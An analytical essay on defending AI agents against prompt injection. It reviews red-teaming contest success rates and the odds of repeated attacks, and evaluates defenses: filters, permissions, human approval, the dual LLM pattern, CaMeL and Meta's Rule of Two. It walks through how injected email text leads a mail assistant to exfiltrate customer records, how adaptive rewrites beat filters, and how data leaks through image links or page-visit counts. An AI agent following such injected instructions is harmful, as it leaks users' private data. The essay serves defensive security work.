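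Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's AI testing center, stresses that attackers broke every model at least once. One of those models was SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who beats the most resistant model has a good chance against the rest.

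The contest gave attackers some unrealistic help. They could read the conversation before their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. But they also note that adaptive attackers have beaten many published defenses, including some that were reported to stop every attack.

Developers don't regard prompt injection as solved either. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest had run five more times by August 2026, and the AI company Reflection was sponsoring another bug bounty with other leading labs, this one targeting agent software in actual use.

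### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n attempts that each succeed with probability p. Cutting p to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is back at about 63%.

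Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times has probably met a hard one. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that every attack succeeds against one application in a hundred and none succeeds against the rest. A hundred attempts on one application would then have only a 1% chance of success.

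The 2025 contest shows the same clustering. Opus 4.5 failed in about 60 of 12,000 attempts, and those failures occurred in only 13 of the contest's 37 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 30. Some of the gap may come from uneven effort, since participants chose which scenarios to attack.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure or reuse a method that worked elsewhere. Across the contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers as a group did not run out of ideas.

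Detecting failed attempts lowers an attacker's chance of success. Suppose again that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but that the defender now has a 5% chance of noticing each failure and shutting the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then about 17%, however long they keep trying, compared with 63% over 100 attempts without detection. This is a strong reason to log failed injections and act on them.

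But detection works only if the defender can see the failed attempts. An attacker can buy an account on the same product, practice there and send the victim only the message that worked. An attacker may also send attempts from many addresses to many users, each of whom sees no more than one.

For these reasons, a low success rate per attempt is a weak basis for giving an agent access to a company's bank account, though it may be good enough for an agent that only summarizes public web pages. Dziemian and colleagues, several of whom work at companies that train the models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta), also conclude that model training is not enough. They call for systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it, which is essentially Dawson's position.

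## The layered controls Dawson recommends

Dawson recommends limiting agents through defense in depth, which means using several independent controls so that the failure of one does not cause a breach. Most of the controls appear in the 2023 Cohere article, and two later interviews add advice on planning and testing. Much of the list is not original to Dawson. The advice on plugins matches, almost point by point, a list Rehberger published earlier in 2023 in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*.

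### Threat modeling and trust boundaries

In the WE'RE IN! interview, Dawson said threat modeling should start in the design phase, and suggested asking what the AI adds to the existing software. A chatbot still runs on ordinary servers and networks, which need their usual protections. The AI adds a component that reads outside text and may act on it.

In practice, a team draws the parts of the application, adds an arrow for each flow of data, and marks a trust boundary wherever data arrives from a less trusted part. According to Shostack + Associates' *PHANTOM-B*, a guide to threats against LLMs, these diagrams need no new symbols for language models. STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of threat, still applies to the whole system. The harder question is where to put the boundary. For agents that use tools, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, trust the user and draw the line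 at any outside content that a tool returns. A team worried only about hostile users would mark the chat box and miss every email and web page. (A public chatbot needs both boundaries, since its users are strangers too.)

Dawson recommends threat modeling in both the machine learning and software life cycles. For a company that rents its model, the machine learning life cycle may involve little more than switching to a new version. But a new version may respond differently to the same injected text, so the team should repeat its tests.

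Dawson also warned against using the OWASP list as a "stopgap", because it leaves out some risks and some entries will not apply to a given company. A company that uses an open-source model has little reason to fear model theft and more reason to worry about the internal database it has connected to the model. On Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, Dawson advised each company to write its own taxonomy of what it most wants to protect and work down from there. This is good advice, because a developer could go through all ten OWASP entries without noticing that an assistant reads email from strangers and can also send out customer records.

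A threat model doesn't block attacks by itself, and Dawson acknowledged that it isn't a silver bullet. It can prevent a team from granting a dangerous permission, but it fails if the diagram omits a route, such as images in the language model's answers, or if somebody connects a new tool without updating the diagram.

### Plugins, contracts and permissions

Dawson's advice to distrust plugins is hard to enforce fully. An application can check that a plugin's reply has the right format and length, but a hostile sentence in a correctly formatted email passes that check. Rehberger also advised that plugins should not blindly trust requests from ChatGPT, because the model may be a confused deputy. Dawson left out this second part, which matters more for the mail assistant because the mail server relied on the employee's credentials when it sent the stolen records. OpenAI's *Agent security in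 the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorized to take.

Rehberger and Dawson call for a "security contract" for plugins to make clear who is responsible for what, but neither gives an example. For a tool that sends mail, a contract might require the application to show the employee the full message and the tool to reject any request the employee hasn't confirmed. Someone would still have to write code to enforce the contract. *LLM07*, OWASP's entry on plugins, is more specific. It recommends exposing as few functions as possible, using a standard such as OAuth2 to control access, and requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions.

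Dawson also recommends tailoring permissions for sensitive information and treating any plugin that handles personal data or impersonates the user as high-risk. Removing a permission is probably the most dependable of these controls, because no prompt can make a tool do something its account lacks permission to do. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software developers, recommends read-only access where possible and temporary access to live company data.

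Tight permissions can also keep an assistant from doing legitimate work. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, a defense that restricts an agent's tool calls to those the user's request seems to need. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points. On a more open-ended set, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defense and only 6.7% with Progent.

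Another defense, ROPE, allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it traces back to the user. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of the open-ended tasks, and attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time, down from 59.1%. Several of ROPE's developers also ran this test, so others need to confirm the result. It suggests that when people complain about lost functions, developers should try more precise permissions, based on where a value came from, before giving up on strict ones.

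### Human approval

Dawson wants a person to oversee what plugins do, particularly in high-stakes functions, and wants to stop one plugin from invoking another. In Rehberger's earlier demonstration of the risk, ChatGPT read a hostile web page through one plugin, fetched the user's latest email through another from the automation company Zapier, and sent a summary to the attacker's server.

Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation. Rehberger thought the authentication was important because an attacker could otherwise inject text instructing ChatGPT to click any confirmation link that appeared in the chat. Dawson's article does not mention this detail, but an approval button gives no protection if the model can press it.

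The usual objection to asking users for approval is that they give it by habit. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, since the point of an assistant is to save them tedium. The best reply is to ask less often. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose that an agent read low-risk data freely, ask for a light confirmation when untrusted data would change something in the user's own files, and need much stricter approval for email or payments. They offer no evidence that people would read the remaining requests carefully. Developers can also misjudge which actions are low-risk, as Microsoft did when it let Copilot Cowork send mail to the user's own inbox without asking.

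Approval probably works best when the action is rare and the user can recognize a wrong value, such as an unfamiliar bank account. It is a poor defense against a misleading summary, because the user would have to read the original to catch the error.

### Filters

Dawson recommends an input blocklist or an output filter, though only when discussing attackers who extract a model's training data. Developers also use filters against injection. An input filter checks outside text for hidden instructions, and an output filter checks the model's answer for things such as outside links.

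Input filters often fail once the attacker adapts. Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker who did not know which defense was in place and could see only whether each attack worked. A language model diagnosed each failure and rewrote the injection, up to six times. PIGuard, an injection filter, had stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, only 4.6% did. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison describes a harsher test by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Automated attacks beat PIGuard 71% of the time and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses the researchers tested.

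Attacks are hard to filter partly because some user requests are open-ended. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, an attacker can add an item that looks like all the others, leaving nothing suspicious for a filter to detect. On requests this open, 54.2% of the rewritten attacks got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 17.3% when the user had spelled out the whole action. The filter also cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed.

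A filter can still be worth having if it stops crude attacks with little overhead and logs the attempts, provided that the attacks it misses can't do serious harm. Fixed rules on output are more reliable than guesses about intent, because a program can check for certain whether an answer contains an outside image. The Salesforce and Superhuman leaks show that even these rules depend on an accurate list of approved sites.

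### Isolation and the dual LLM pattern

Dawson covers isolation in one sentence, suggesting "using kernel-based LLMs versus sandbox LLMs". The phrase almost certainly comes from Rehberger's list, which includes "Kernel LLM vs. Sandbox LLMs" and a reference to Willison's dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, an assistant uses both models together, although Dawson's wording reads like a choice between two products. The pattern is a form of privilege separation, which means dividing a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few permissions.

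The privileged model (Rehberger's "kernel") takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside content. The quarantined model (the "sandbox") reads outside content and has no tools. Between them sits a controller, an ordinary program that stores text under variable names. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the data moves as follows:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model, which asks it to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
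2. The controller fetches the email. The privileged model learns only that VAR1 now exists, and asks for a summary of it.
3. The controller puts the text of the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, again without seeing what it contains.

Hostile instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they can't reach the model that can use tools. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on. A single mistake in the controller that lets free text through would undo the protection. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use.

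Developers also isolate agents by running them in a container, which cuts a program off from the rest of the computer. The container protects files outside it and can block network access, but *Agentic AI and Security* points out that an agent can still leak anything inside the container if it reads hostile text and can reach the internet.

### CaMeL and the Rule of Two

Two designs from 2025 specify much more than Dawson's article. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") fixes a flaw in the dual LLM pattern, which protects the list of actions but not the values that go into them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the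 address. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there while following its plan correctly.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Bob's address came from the notes, so if the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and asks the user. Because the check is ordinary code, rewording the attack does not help.

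Reports disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Tallam and Miller give its completion rate as 67%. In their own AgentDojo tests, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses overall, but on four of five models it also reduced completed tasks the most, more than the filters that cut them by a quarter to a half. All five models were small and cheap, and CaMeL needs a privileged model that is good at writing programs, so the loss might be smaller with a stronger model. *ToolFence* (2026), a study of a rival defense, also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

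CaMeL has gaps too. Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Information can also leak without any forbidden value passing through a tool. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a program fetches a web page a number of times equal to a secret number, and whoever runs the site learns the secret by counting the visits. This resembles the trick that used Claude's page visits to spell out a user's name.

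Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule and involves no new software. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as human approval. Willison welcomed the rule, then objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things could do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters, so such an agent could act only somewhere like a test environment. Meta then changed the label on the permitted pairs of properties from "safe" to "lower risk". A reviewer can apply the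 rule in a few minutes, but the result depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as sensitive or untrusted.

### Continuous testing

Dawson told *Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks* that companies should make continuous red teaming part of model development, much as they already run automated scans on code. An annual test is not enough because models do not always respond the same way and a later change can undo a fix. Dawson's employer, Dreadnode, develops red teaming tools and so benefits from this advice, but the reasoning is sound.

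Testing finds weaknesses but doesn't block them. As with models, fixed attacks can make a defense look better than it is. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any filter added to that agent would appear to work almost perfectly. Bug bounties, like the public contests, bring in people who adapt their attacks. Dawson also asks companies to promise not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith, since fear of legal action may keep them silent.

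### Applying the controls to the mail assistant

The table shows where each control would interrupt the attack on the sales staff's mail assistant.

| Control | Step it can stop | How the attack can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The hostile email enters the prompt | The attacker words it as an ordinary order |
| No access to records while reading new mail | The model searches customer records | Someone restores the access to make the assistant useful |
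| Dual LLM pattern | The model searches customer records | The attacker corrupts a name or address taken from the email |
| CaMeL policy on recipients | The application emails the records | The policy is too loose, or the employee approves the message |
| Human approval of outgoing mail | The application emails the records | The employee approves by habit |
| Ban on outside images | The summary leaks data through an image address | The assistant can still send mail |

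A container would not stop any of these steps, because the assistant reaches the mailbox and the records through connections the company gave it on purpose.

This assistant has all three properties, so it violates the Rule of Two. For a similar email agent, Meta suggests restricting any one of them. Reading mail only from trusted senders would not suit a sales team whose customers are often strangers, and removing the customer records would defeat the assistant's purpose. The remaining option is to control what the assistant sends.

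CaMeL could enforce that control, but a rule that trusts only known recipients would also interrupt many replies to real customers, because their addresses also arrive in emails from unknown senders. A better policy would allow the assistant to send a customer's details only to the address already in that customer's record. The attacker could then obtain only their own details. If the assistant could also edit records, the attacker might get it to change the stored address first, so the company would need to require approval for address changes too.

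### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose an input filter misses 10% of attacks and the model, on its own, follows 2% of injected instructions. If the two failures are independent, 0.2% of attacks succeed. But if every message that would fool the model also gets past the filter, 2% succeed, the same as with no filter. The real rate is probably in between, because the filter is often a language model too and an attacker can adjust one message until it gets past both.

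The researchers quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe while they and their defenses depend on current language models. A model-based safeguard can even make things worse. In a case Willison (2026) reported in August, a safety classifier let a malicious program start and then blocked the command meant to stop it. Willison has also worried that "defense in depth" sounds reassuring when a determined attacker can still get through.

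This is a serious objection to stacking filters, but a weaker one to Dawson's list, which includes controls that do not rely on a model's judgment. A missing permission or a fixed rule about recipients fails for different reasons than a classifier does. At least one layer between untrusted text and a harmful action should be a control that does not rely on a model's judgment. Dawson does not require this, so a developer could follow the article's call for a "multi-layered approach" with three filters that all miss the same attacks.

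Much of the advice is also too general to check. An auditor could test whether one plugin can invoke another, or whether users can see a plugin's permissions. But Dawson does not define a high-stakes function, list what a security contract should contain or explain how the two kinds of LLM should exchange data. The article is a short overview for companies with very different products, and threat modeling is supposed to supply the details. That leaves the hardest decisions to readers who may have little experience with them. Developers could reasonably believe they had followed the article whether they had built a mail assistant on CaMeL or just given it a blocklist and a confirmation button.
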